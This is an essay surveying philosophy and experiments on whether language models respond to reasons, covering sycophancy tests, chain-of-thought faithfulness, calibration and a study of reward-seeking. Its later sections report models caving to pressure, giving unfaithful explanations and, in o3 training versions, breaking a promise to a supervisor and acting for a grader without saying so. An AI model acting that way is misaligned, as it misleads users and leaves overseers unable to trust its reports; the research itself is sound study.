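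Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity. The person must recognise reasons in a regular, comprehensible pattern, but need only be able to act on a sufficient reason in some possible situation. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) discusses Alfred Mele's objection that the standard for reactivity is too low. Mele imagines an agoraphobic man who would leave his house if it were on fire, but for almost no other reason. The man meets the standard for reactivity but hardly seems in control of staying indoors.

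McHugh, in *Attitudinal Control*, applies the theory to belief. People can't believe things at will. Someone offered a fortune to believe that the sky is green would fail. Still, people criticise one another for foolish beliefs, which suggests that they have some control over what they believe. McHugh argues that they control their beliefs by revising them in response to reasons, without first deciding to. A person is responsible for a belief only if it comes from a mechanism, such as memory or reasoning, that is her own and is both receptive and reactive to reasons for belief. Paranoid delusions don't meet the receptivity condition, because the person doesn't recognise any counterevidence as counterevidence. A repressed belief, or a prejudice that someone sincerely disavows but still has, doesn't meet the reactivity condition.

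One can test for these capacities by keeping the mechanism the same, varying the reasons and seeing what changes. Suppose a language model has told the tired patient that her thyroid is underactive, citing her symptoms and the high hormone reading. Each row of the table starts from that conversation and makes one change.

| Change | Responsive answer | Failure of receptivity | Failure of reactivity |
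|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence added: a fresh blood sample gives a normal reading | Becomes less confident and suggests finding out why the readings differ | Counts the normal reading in favour of the diagnosis | Acknowledges the conflict but stays just as confident |
| Evidence removed: the laboratory reports that the first sample came from someone else | Withdraws the diagnosis, or keeps it only as one possible cause of her symptoms | Goes on citing the reading | Accepts that the reading is void, then repeats the diagnosis |
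| Mere insistence: she writes three times that it must be anaemia | Keeps the diagnosis and explains why | Treats the repetition as evidence of anaemia | Notes that she has given no new evidence, then switches to anaemia |

A responsive model changes its answer in the first two rows but not the third, whereas an easily swayed model changes it in all three and a stubborn one in none. But insistence can sometimes be evidence. If the patient were a haematologist who had just looked at her own blood under a microscope, the model should give her confidence some weight.

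An authority must respond to reasons more reliably than McHugh's condition requires. He allows that people can be responsible for wishful beliefs, as long as there are situations in which they would resist the wish. Van Loon (2018) argues in *Responsibility for Self-Deception* that self-deceived beliefs, as Mele understands them, always satisfy the condition. *The Reasons-Responsiveness Account of Doxastic Responsibility and the Basing Relation* argues that a belief can satisfy it without the believer being responsible for that belief. Whoever is right about responsibility, the patient needs a source that usually responds well to reasons, not just one that can respond to them. A model that gave up a wrong diagnosis only when the evidence was overwhelming would be like Mele's agoraphobic.

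### Conforming to reasons and believing for them

In philosophy, "basing" is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. Two doctors might read the same test results and both conclude that the patient's thyroid is underactive. The first concludes this from the hormone level. The second thinks that every tired patient has an underactive thyroid, and would have given the same diagnosis if the reading had been normal. Both beliefs fit the evidence, but only the first doctor's belief is based on it.

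*Virtues and Rules in Epistemology* (Greco 2001) describes birds that conform to a rule without grasping it. When the birds feed from several sources, they eventually distribute their visits in a way that matches an algorithm for getting the most food. Greco thinks it would be a stretch to say that they follow the algorithm, because they are not even potentially aware of it.

Most epistemologists think that basing a belief on a reason is at least partly causal, but not every causal connection is enough. If a printout of a patient's hormone level startled a doctor so much that she fell, hit her head and woke up convinced that the patient had a thyroid problem, the hormone level would have caused her belief without being her reason for it. People form many beliefs automatically, but McHugh holds that someone believes that a wall is white *because* it looks white only if she is disposed to reason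 from its appearance to its colour, for example when challenged.

Paul Boghossian sets a stricter requirement for inference in *What Is Inference?* (2014). Under his taking condition, a thinker infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it because of that. He contrasts inference with mere association, using the example of a habitually depressed man. When the man thinks that he is having fun, this regularly makes him think of how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he doesn't take his enjoyment to be evidence of suffering, so he has not inferred anything.

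The main objection is that the condition starts a regress, similar to a puzzle Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Suppose that for the doctor to take a high hormone level to support the diagnosis is for her to have a further belief that it does. To draw her conclusion from the hormone level and this further belief, she must take the two together to support it. That requires another belief, and so on without end. If taking a premise to support a conclusion always meant having a further belief, nobody could finish an inference.

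Boghossian considers treating taking as following a rule, but rules raise a similar difficulty. Greco points out that if people had to believe that a rule's conditions held before they could follow it to form a belief, they would need a rule for forming that first belief too. Greco discusses John Pollock's solution, which is that reasoning is a skill like riding a bicycle. A cyclist follows a learned pattern of behaviour without consulting a description of it. Greco objects that this makes following a rule too easy, since the birds have also acquired a pattern. Boghossian suggests that rule-following may not be explainable in simpler terms.

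Greco then argues that knowledge doesn't require rules for reasoning at all. He borrows Thomas Reid's idea of creatures whose perceptual beliefs come from the effect of light on their eyes, with no conscious sensation in between. Greco thinks these creatures would clearly know about their surroundings if they got around as well as humans do and took account of counterevidence.

Training a system to produce well-supported answers guarantees neither basing nor taking, because training can reward a shortcut that gives the right outputs. If nearly all the tired patients in the training examples had thyroid disease, a model could score well while ignoring the hormone level, like the second doctor. But training can also produce a system whose answer depends on the hormone level in the right way, and basing in the causal sense requires little more. Lindsey and colleagues changed a model's next question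 by suppressing an unstated diagnosis inside it, which suggests that some models do have such dependence. On McHugh's view, the model must also be disposed to reason from the hormone level to the diagnosis. Models readily produce such reasoning when challenged, but they may be inventing a justification afterwards, as people sometimes do, and the reasoning counts only if the same considerations produced the answer.

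Whether a model meets the taking condition depends on what taking is. If it is always a further belief, the regress excludes human beings as well. If it is a learned skill, a trained network is a plausible candidate. If it is a conscious act or something that can't be explained further, the test in the table can't establish whether a machine performs it. The taking condition therefore gives no independent reason to exclude machines, because excluding them requires an assumption about consciousness or about what rule-following is. Basing matters more to the patient than taking does, because the doctor with the shortcut will be wrong as soon as a tired patient has some other illness.

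### Whether a machine can be conscientious

Conscientiousness in Zagzebski's sense involves aiming at the truth, which seems to require wanting to reach it. The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), by Hicks, Humphries and Slater, similarly argues that language models are indifferent to whether their outputs are true. If conscientiousness requires caring about truth, and machines care about nothing, then no machine is conscientious, however accurate it is.

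A defender of AI authority can accept this and reply that the doctor's caring helps her patient by making her reread the printout, look for evidence against her first idea and admit when she doesn't know. A machine with a stable disposition to do the same things would give the patient the same benefits. Such dispositions are central to Ernest Sosa's theory of knowledge. In Comesaña's reconstruction, a stable disposition to believe a proposition under conditions *C* is a competence if and only if it would not easily produce a false belief under *C*. The definition doesn't require any particular motive. Marchal and colleagues similarly note that, on reliabilist views, a system can give justified outputs without understanding the truth, as long as it tracks the truth reliably.

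The weak point of this reply is the conditions *C*. A model rewarded for correct answers may give true answers to questions its developers could check, and answers that please people to questions they couldn't. A doctor who cares about the truth has a motive to be accurate even in situations her teachers never foresaw, including ones where a false answer would please everybody and nobody would find out. Her caring is therefore evidence that her disposition to be accurate extends to new conditions.

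Caring is only evidence of reliability. A devoted doctor can be careless, and a doctor who is careful only because she fears lawsuits may be excellent. If a patient knows that both doctors' diagnoses are equally accurate across the same range of cases, he has as much reason to believe one as the other. So a stable disposition to answer accurately can substitute for caring, but users need evidence of which cases it covers, and they can't get this from the machine's motives.

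### When an agent rejects its own conclusion

Part of being conscientious is monitoring one's own reasoning. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that some AI agents would be making a mistake if they gave up a conclusion they judged unjustified, even though it seems obvious that an agent should do so.

Agolli imagines an agent that examines a software library and concludes, by sound reasoning, that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record mistakenly warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't identify an error. The agent still believes its conclusion, but its self-assessment accepts the warning. Self-assessment is Agolli's term for the part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified. The agent's state is epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also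 believing that one's present evidence doesn't justify the belief.

A designer could remove the conflict by adding a rule that withdraws every conclusion that fails the self-assessment, or by training the agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree. Many philosophers hold that akrasia is never rational, but this doesn't determine which attitude the agent should give up. On defeat views, the misleading warning removes the agent's justification, so the agent should drop its conclusion. On Michael Titelbaum's right-reason view, it should drop the mistaken self-assessment. Level-splitting views allow it to keep both, since the source code can support the conclusion while the warning supports the self-assessment.

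The best defence of the veto avoids this dispute. An agent that can't tell good warnings from bad ones can only obey them all or ignore them all, and if most are right, it does better to obey them all. Agolli takes this argument from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who thinks people normally can't do better, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect.

An AI agent might be able to do better if it were what Agolli calls dissociated. The process that decides whether to keep a conclusion would use an internal signal of whether the reasoning was sound, but the agent's self-assessment would have no access to that signal or its record. Agolli illustrates this with 1,000 invented cases in which the agent has received a warning, 900 with unsound reasoning and 100 with sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion scores 1, keeping an unsound one scores −1, and withdrawing either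 scores 0, so obeying every warning scores 0 and ignoring every warning scores −800.

Now suppose the signal is present in 95% of sound cases and 5% of unsound ones, and the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. It keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones, for a score of 50. The self-assessment uses a different cue, such as a fallible check of the disputed step, and approves a conclusion only when that check is favourable.

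| Signal | Check | Sound | Unsound | Agent's response | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Withdraws | Approves |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 | Withdraws | Rejects |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But a veto would make a difference only in the 101 cases in the second row, where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those. The veto would therefore lower the score from 50 to 37. An assessment that is right 92% of the time can be wrong more often than right in the cases where it would change the outcome, because it is likely to be wrong when it disagrees with a good signal.

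The result depends on how good the signal is. Among the 940 cases that the self-assessment rejects, 60 are sound and 880 unsound. For the agent to score better without the veto, the signal must therefore be more than 880/60, or about 14.7, times as likely in a sound case as in an unsound one. In Agolli's example it is 19 times as likely. If it appeared in 10% of the rejected unsound cases instead of 5%, the agent would keep 57 sound conclusions and 88 unsound ones against its self-assessment, and the veto would improve its score by 31.

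An agent's self-assessment provides useful information even when it shouldn't overrule the agent. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 it judges unjustified are unsound, compared with only 1 of the 39 it judges justified. Suppose that reporting a conclusion to others scores the same as keeping it, and that for 0.2 points per conclusion the agent can first verify the reasoning and withhold any unsound report. Reporting the 101 conclusions judged unjustified scores 13 points without verification and 36.8 with it. For the other 39, verification lowers the total. The agent does best if it keeps the 101 conclusions, continues to judge them unjustified, and has them checked before reporting them.

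Training for agreement has a different weakness. Agolli describes an auditing agent that finds two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The agent's self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it anyway. From the outside, this conflict looks like the software agent's, but it needs the opposite correction. A reward for agreement doesn't distinguish between the two conflicts, and the auditing agent could earn it by learning to approve whatever it already believed, which would make its self-assessments uninformative.

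Agolli proposes an alternative, Comparative Authority, in which a negative self-assessment calls for scrutiny but not automatically for withdrawal. He argues that designers should let the self-assessment overrule the agent only if they have evidence that doing so helps the agent separate sound from unsound reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. They should also give the self-assessment access to reliable information that already guides the agent, while preserving its independent checks.

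A worse-informed process shouldn't overrule a better-informed one, but a good overall record doesn't show which process is better informed where they disagree. Agolli's numbers establish only that this problem is possible. He cites evidence that models contain information about their errors that their self-reports miss. But those studies measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound, and none shows that any current system is dissociated in his sense. Conflicting answers to two prompts don't by themselves amount to akrasia either. To show that an agent had two attitudes, researchers would have to change the signal and find that only its conclusions changed, then change the evaluator's record and find that only its self-assessments changed. The case against the veto would still stand if the conflict were between two processes rather than two beliefs.

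The argument is a problem for McHugh's two-part test. The software agent seems to fail on reactivity, like someone with a prejudice she disavows, because it keeps its conclusion even when it judges that the conclusion lacks support. Yet its conclusions track the quality of its reasoning better than they would if it revised them to fit that judgment. The same could be true of a model in the table that accepts an objection and then repeats its diagnosis. That is usually a fault, but the diagnosis may rest on good evidence that the model's comments leave out.

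It also weakens self-reflection as a requirement for authority. In Agolli's example, 57 of the 95 sound conclusions that the agent keeps would fail Zagzebski's test of surviving conscientious self-reflection. Zagzebski could reply that the agent's reflection is incomplete because it should cover everything in the agent's mind, including the signal. This reply is fair and agrees with Agolli's proposal to give the self-assessment better information. But it makes complete self-reflection a goal for designers, while the patient has to deal with whatever self-assessment her model has now. If the model gives a diagnosis and then, when she asks whether it is sure, answers that the diagnosis was unjustified, she has good reason to get another blood test but not yet to conclude that her thyroid is normal.

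## Experiments on how language models respond to reasons

Researchers have tested whether language models revise their answers when the evidence changes and keep them when a user merely insists. Others have examined whether a model's explanations match what produced its answers, whether its confidence tracks its accuracy, and whether training teaches it to give whatever answer a grader rewards.

### Pressure without evidence

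Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. In the simplest test, a researcher lets a model answer a question and then asks "Are you sure?" *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an early result in which this question alone changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. Rates vary widely even among small models. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), pushback with no content changed 38.6% of one Llama model's usable answers and 10.7% of a Mistral model's.

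A model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake, so the change isn't always a fault. The answer may also change by chance, since models choose their words partly at random. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated these possibilities in about 760,000 replayed conversations with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each replay contained a question, an answer and one line of pushback. A matching control left out the pushback, so the difference between the two gave the effect of that line alone.

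One set of questions described 240 everyday situations and asked whether the narrator had acted wrongly. When the user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without offering another, the effect was only 4.7 points. The dispute had a larger effect than the opinion on Claude Haiku 4.5 (21.7 points versus 13.1). Neither affected Claude Opus 5. Across the models, susceptibility to opinions was almost unrelated to susceptibility to disputes, so a single sycophancy score can be misleading.

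The effects were nearly 40 points larger on questions where a model gave different answers when asked repeatedly than on questions where it always gave the same one. This is partly reasonable, since someone who is unsure should be easier to persuade. A contrary opinion, such as a thoughtful friend's, can also be a reason to reconsider a moral question.

An arithmetic task removes this ambiguity. Huang and Zhang asked six of the models to follow two counters through a short program and judge whether one counter ended above a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51.1 percentage points when the user stated a contrary opinion and 65.2 when the user mildly disputed the answer. This pressure made the model check its work. Only 15% of its replies showed a calculation in the control condition, but 70–91% did under four of the six polite challenges, and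 most of those replies ended with the correct answer.

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without checking. When a user stated a contrary opinion, it abandoned correct answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When it replied under pressure without showing a calculation, it changed its answer 98% of the time. In one replay, it wrote that it was recalculating but showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value.

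Sonnet 4.6 often responded well when it changed its answer. Although the user's insistence was not evidence about the counters, it prompted the model to check, and the check gave it a reason to change the answer. By a simple count of changed answers, both models would look sycophantic. Most of the models ran with little or no extended reasoning, so the results may not hold when the same models reason at length.

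People also yield to pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after hearing several other people give the same wrong answer, and they went along with the group about a third of the time. They faced a unanimous group rather than one questioner, so this rate isn't directly comparable to those for language models. Still, ruling out every source that sometimes yields to pressure would rule out most people.

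### Revising an answer on evidence

A model that never changed its answer would resist all pressure, but it would also ignore new evidence, such as test results. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, therefore tested four small open models in two ways. When a model had answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it had answered incorrectly, the researchers gave it a note containing evidence for the right answer, presented either as a reference or as the user's opinion.

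| Model | Gave up a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer, given a reference note | Corrected a wrong answer, given the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models changed correct answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when given evidence. Qwen3-8B was much more selective. All four models gave the note less weight when it came from the user than when it came from a reference work, which may be sensible, because a reference work is usually more reliable than a stranger's opinion.

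Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, this lowered Llama-3.1's rate of yielding by 32.9 points, but it also lowered the rate at which the model corrected itself from a reference note by 53.7 points. This trade-off was common, but on questions about obscure people and things, the same kind of training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and increased correction by 9.6. If a developer reports only that a new model is less sycophantic, the model may therefore also have become less likely to correct its errors.

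Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, compared how far a model's confidence moves with how far it should move. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice that supposedly came from another language model with a stated accuracy. The researchers had invented the adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy.

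Let *p* be the model's initial confidence in its answer and *r* the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, gives the confidence the model should then have in its original answer:

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*)

If the model is 80% confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time, *p*′ is about 0.63, so the model should keep its answer with less confidence. More generally, it should switch only if *r* is greater than *p*. In some trials the researchers replaced the model's first answer with "xx", so that it could not see what it had chosen. Gemma then switched far too readily:

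| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal reasoner switches below this confidence | Gemma usually switched below this confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma usually followed an adviser that was no better than a coin toss, being right half the time on questions with two options, unless Gemma's own confidence was above 0.77. On average, disagreement changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes's theorem, while agreement changed it by about the right amount. Gemma did respond to the relevant reasons in the right direction, switching more often when the adviser was more accurate and less often when Gemma had initially been more confident.

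Seeing its own first answer had the opposite effect on Gemma. When the adviser disagreed, the model changed its answer in 85.0% of cases if its first answer was hidden but only 39.2% if it was visible. Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence by about 0.21, even though it gave no new information about the city. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep answers they could see. Huang and Zhang found a similar pattern in newer models, which repeated an answer already in the conversation more often than they would have given it afresh.

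Psychologists call this a choice-supportive bias, and people have it too. In one experiment that Kumaran and colleagues describe, people first judged which way a field of dots was moving, and their later estimates of the exact direction leaned towards that first judgment. People also look for information that supports their choices, whereas Gemma gave too much weight to information against its own. The experiment with hidden answers has no human equivalent, because researchers can't erase a person's memory of what they just said.

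In an ordinary conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers, Gemma's two errors partly cancelled out. After contrary advice, its confidence was on average only 0.086 too high. Because this result depends on both errors, it could easily change if training removed one of them. A patient who wants a second opinion from the same model would probably do better to ask in a new conversation, where the first diagnosis can't influence the second.

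### Whether stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines this reasoning as faithful if its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. If a model's diagnosis depends on a patient's hormone level but its explanation mentions only tiredness, the explanation is unfaithful even if the diagnosis is correct.

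Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model chooses C with the hint but not without it, the hint probably affected the answer, and faithful reasoning would mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reports that two reasoning models usually did not mention the hint. Written reasoning can therefore omit something that changed the answer, but the result does not show that the rest of the reasoning had no effect.

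Later evidence is mixed. In *Lie to Me* (2026), three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than similar models without that training. The comparison used only hints about what the user believed, on one set of exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* looked for unfaithfulness without planting hints. One sign of unfaithfulness is giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different justification each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. Reasoning models did better on such tests but were still not entirely faithful.

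A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Huang and Zhang replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's first answer to the arithmetic questions with prepared text, then applied pressure. When the text gave only the final value and verdict, pressure made the model abandon the answer 17 to 32 percentage points more often than in the control. When the text contained a full and correct derivation, the increase was only 4 to 6 points, so the derivation made the model less likely to abandon the answer.

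A derivation with a planted error also made the model more likely to keep the resulting wrong answer when a user disputed it. But the model still distinguished sound derivations from faulty ones to some extent. In the two dispute conditions, it corrected the faulty derivation in 57% and 38% of replies and abandoned the sound one in only 6% and 4%. The experiment was small, and when Huang and Zhang repeated it on new problems, it was uncertain whether correct derivations made the model more likely to keep its answer.

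The results on moral questions were less encouraging. In many cases, a paragraph of filler that claimed careful thought but contained no argument protected a verdict nearly as well as a real rationale. Much of the effect came from the length and form of the text rather than the reasons in it.

People give unfaithful explanations too. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned its position. A doctor may likewise be unaware of some influences on her diagnosis. Her explanation can still be useful if it includes the considerations that would change her mind, and the same applies to a model's. If a model cites the hormone level, the patient can ask what the model would conclude from a normal reading, which tests the explanation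 better than judging how convincing it sounds.

### Confidence and consistency

A source is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Kumaran and colleagues took Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. The raw probabilities were too extreme, but after they rescaled them all by one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.09. Gemma was also more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 88% of the time. The model's internal state therefore contained useful information about its own errors.

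A patient normally sees only the words of the answer, which may not express that information. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often models hedged when they were wrong, by expressing doubt or offering alternatives. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of wrong attempts. But the researchers did not measure hedging in correct answers, so a high rate might mean only that a model hedges about everything.

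*Humanity's First Exam* mainly tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. Its 544 questions are divided into 136 groups, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times, without search or other tools.

Their strictest score is the chance that a model is right on four attempts at each of the four questions in a group, or 16 attempts in all. If *c* of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four of them chosen at random are all correct is:

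*C*(*c*, 4) / *C*(6, 4)

Here *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Five correct answers out of six give 5/15, or one third. A group's score is the product of the results for its four questions, so one wrong answer out of 24 lowers the score from 1 to one third.

| Model | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in four attempts | Right four times out of four | Right on all 16 attempts at a group |
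|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's first three scores are almost identical, which means it got nearly every question either always right or always wrong. Repeating a question to check the answer would therefore rarely expose an error. Rewording the question would work better. Among the twelve best models, 61–85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. This also suggests that the models usually had the necessary skill but that small details could stop them from applying it.

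Most of the errors were visual, such as miscounting objects in a picture, and are weak evidence about how models reason. But in 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a riddle after the researchers had changed the condition on which that answer depended, missing a reason to answer differently. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strictest measure from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

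The scores probably understate how consistent models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. On the original questions, individual people working without tools gave the right answer 90.8% of the time, below the best models' scores on a single attempt. Each person answered each question only once and saw none of the variants, so nobody knows how people would do on the strictest measure.

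People and models also had trouble with different tasks. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, where the models often failed. Users therefore can't reliably predict where a model will go wrong from what they find easy themselves.

### Whether training teaches models to please a grader

Developers reward models for answers that a grader scores highly. A model could learn to aim at correct answers or at the grader's approval, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards only correct answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls aiming at the grader's approval "reward-seeking". In one example, a model replied "4" to a user who had asked for a random odd number, when a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

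To measure reward-seeking, the researchers varied what a model learned about its grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy wrote code in the style it had learned the grader preferred, the model was siding with the grader. The researchers gave users the opposite preference because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too.

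*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports tests on four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly. Responses to conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less across versions.

The researchers then applied the method to honesty. In this test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewarded with what the leaders wanted.

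| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was very honest or very dishonest depending on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. When the researchers deliberately trained models to please a particular party, the method usually identified that party, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

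These results show that reinforcement learning can produce a model whose good behaviour depends on what it predicts the grader will reward. A good record on questions that graders can check would not show how such a model answers questions they can't check. The results come from unfinished versions of an older model, mostly on coding tasks, and the increase over training was clear on some tests but weak or uncertain on others. They don't show that any released model gives medical answers to score well with a grader.

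On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the o3 versions wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In at least some cases, then, the model acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it, and reading its reasoning would not reveal this.

### Whether models only imitate judgment

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that language models imitate judgment without performing it. The paper divides human judgment into seven stages, from perception to decisions that reflect a person's values, and claims that models lack something essential at each one. For example, it claims that models rely on correlations in text where people reason about causes, and that a model always has to produce an output, while people can notice that they are unsure and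 withhold judgment.

In their view, a model can rank continuations of a text by how likely they are, but nothing in it separates true ones from false ones. They call it "Epistemia" when plausible language replaces the evaluation of evidence. They think this would persist even if models were always accurate, because it is caused by the way the systems work.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues support this with argument and earlier research rather than a new experiment. Some newer results fit their description. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced text announcing a recalculation but never showed one, and models gave textbook answers to riddles that had been altered so that those answers no longer applied. Filler containing only a claim of careful thought could protect a verdict about as well as an argument.

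Other results count against the strong form of the claim. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that models "entirely" lack metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. But Gemma's confidence was higher for its correct answers than for its wrong ones, and that confidence predicted which answers it would change. They also hold that a model has no internal means of testing or withdrawing a claim, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalculated under pressure and corrected its mistakes much more often than it abandoned correct answers. Bürger and colleagues could tell true statements from false ones by probing a model's internal activity, so at least some models represent the difference.

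They could reply that real judgment requires something more, such as caring about the truth, but then no result about how models behave could support or refute their claim.

The comparison also makes people look better than they are, because it sets the actual failings of models against human judgment at its best. When Kelly and colleagues asked about a treaty for an event that had never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty, although they could have withheld judgment.

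The weaker claim that a fluent answer is poor evidence of careful evaluation still holds. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 come from the same company and faced the same questions, but only one of them usually checked its work under pressure. If the patient disputes her diagnosis and a model replies that it has reconsidered, she can't tell from that reply alone whether she is using a model that usually checks.

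## Whether an authority must answer for what it says

A doctor is answerable for her diagnosis. If she can't justify it when a patient asks, the patient may criticise her or complain to the hospital. A language model can also produce a justification when asked, but there would be no point in complaining to it. Some philosophers conclude that its answers give nobody a reason to believe anything until a person takes responsibility for them.

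### Brandom on assertion

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) bases this conclusion on Robert Brandom's account of assertion. Brandom, whom Sambrotta follows, explains a claim's meaning by its inferential connections to other claims, which speakers ought to respect. For example, the claim that an object is made entirely of copper rules out the claim that it is made entirely of aluminium. A person can still make both claims, but she would be breaking a rule.

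On this account, a speaker who asserts something takes responsibility for justifying it to others and commits herself to acting on it. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old confidently announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't see this as a reason to grab a favourite toy and run. The child doesn't grasp what the words commit a speaker to, so other people need not take the announcement seriously.

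Commitments also depend on other people. A woman may think she is a good chess player, but whether she counts as one depends on the judgment of players she regards as good. Similarly, a speaker is committed to a claim only within a community whose members keep track of one another's claims and hold one another to them. On the assurance view, speakers are also responsible for what they tell people, but Brandom adds that this responsibility is part of what gives their words meaning.

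### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady's argument has five steps:

1. To assert something is to take responsibility for justifying it.
2. Only something that people can hold responsible for its actions can do this.
3. People cannot hold machines responsible for their actions.
4. Therefore, machines cannot assert anything.
5. Therefore, a machine's output can justify a belief only if a person vouches for it.

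The third step comes from the ethics of AI, where Sparrow and Flenady find near-universal agreement that machines are not moral agents. Writers in that field worry about a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm but the people involved had too little control over it to deserve the blame. Sparrow and Flenady argue that this brings a "testimony gap" with it. Their example is autonomous weapons. Many people object to letting a machine decide whom to kill. This is really an objection to acting on the machine's word, so it applies equally if the machine only supplies a list of targets and soldiers attack them as a matter of routine.

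Vouching for a machine means taking responsibility for the reliability of its output. Once a suitable person has done this, others may be justified in relying on the machine too. Sparrow and Flenady think that people overlook the testimony gap because someone has nearly always vouched for the machines they use. For example, a patient who thinks she is relying on a laboratory analyser is, on their view, really relying on the laboratory staff.

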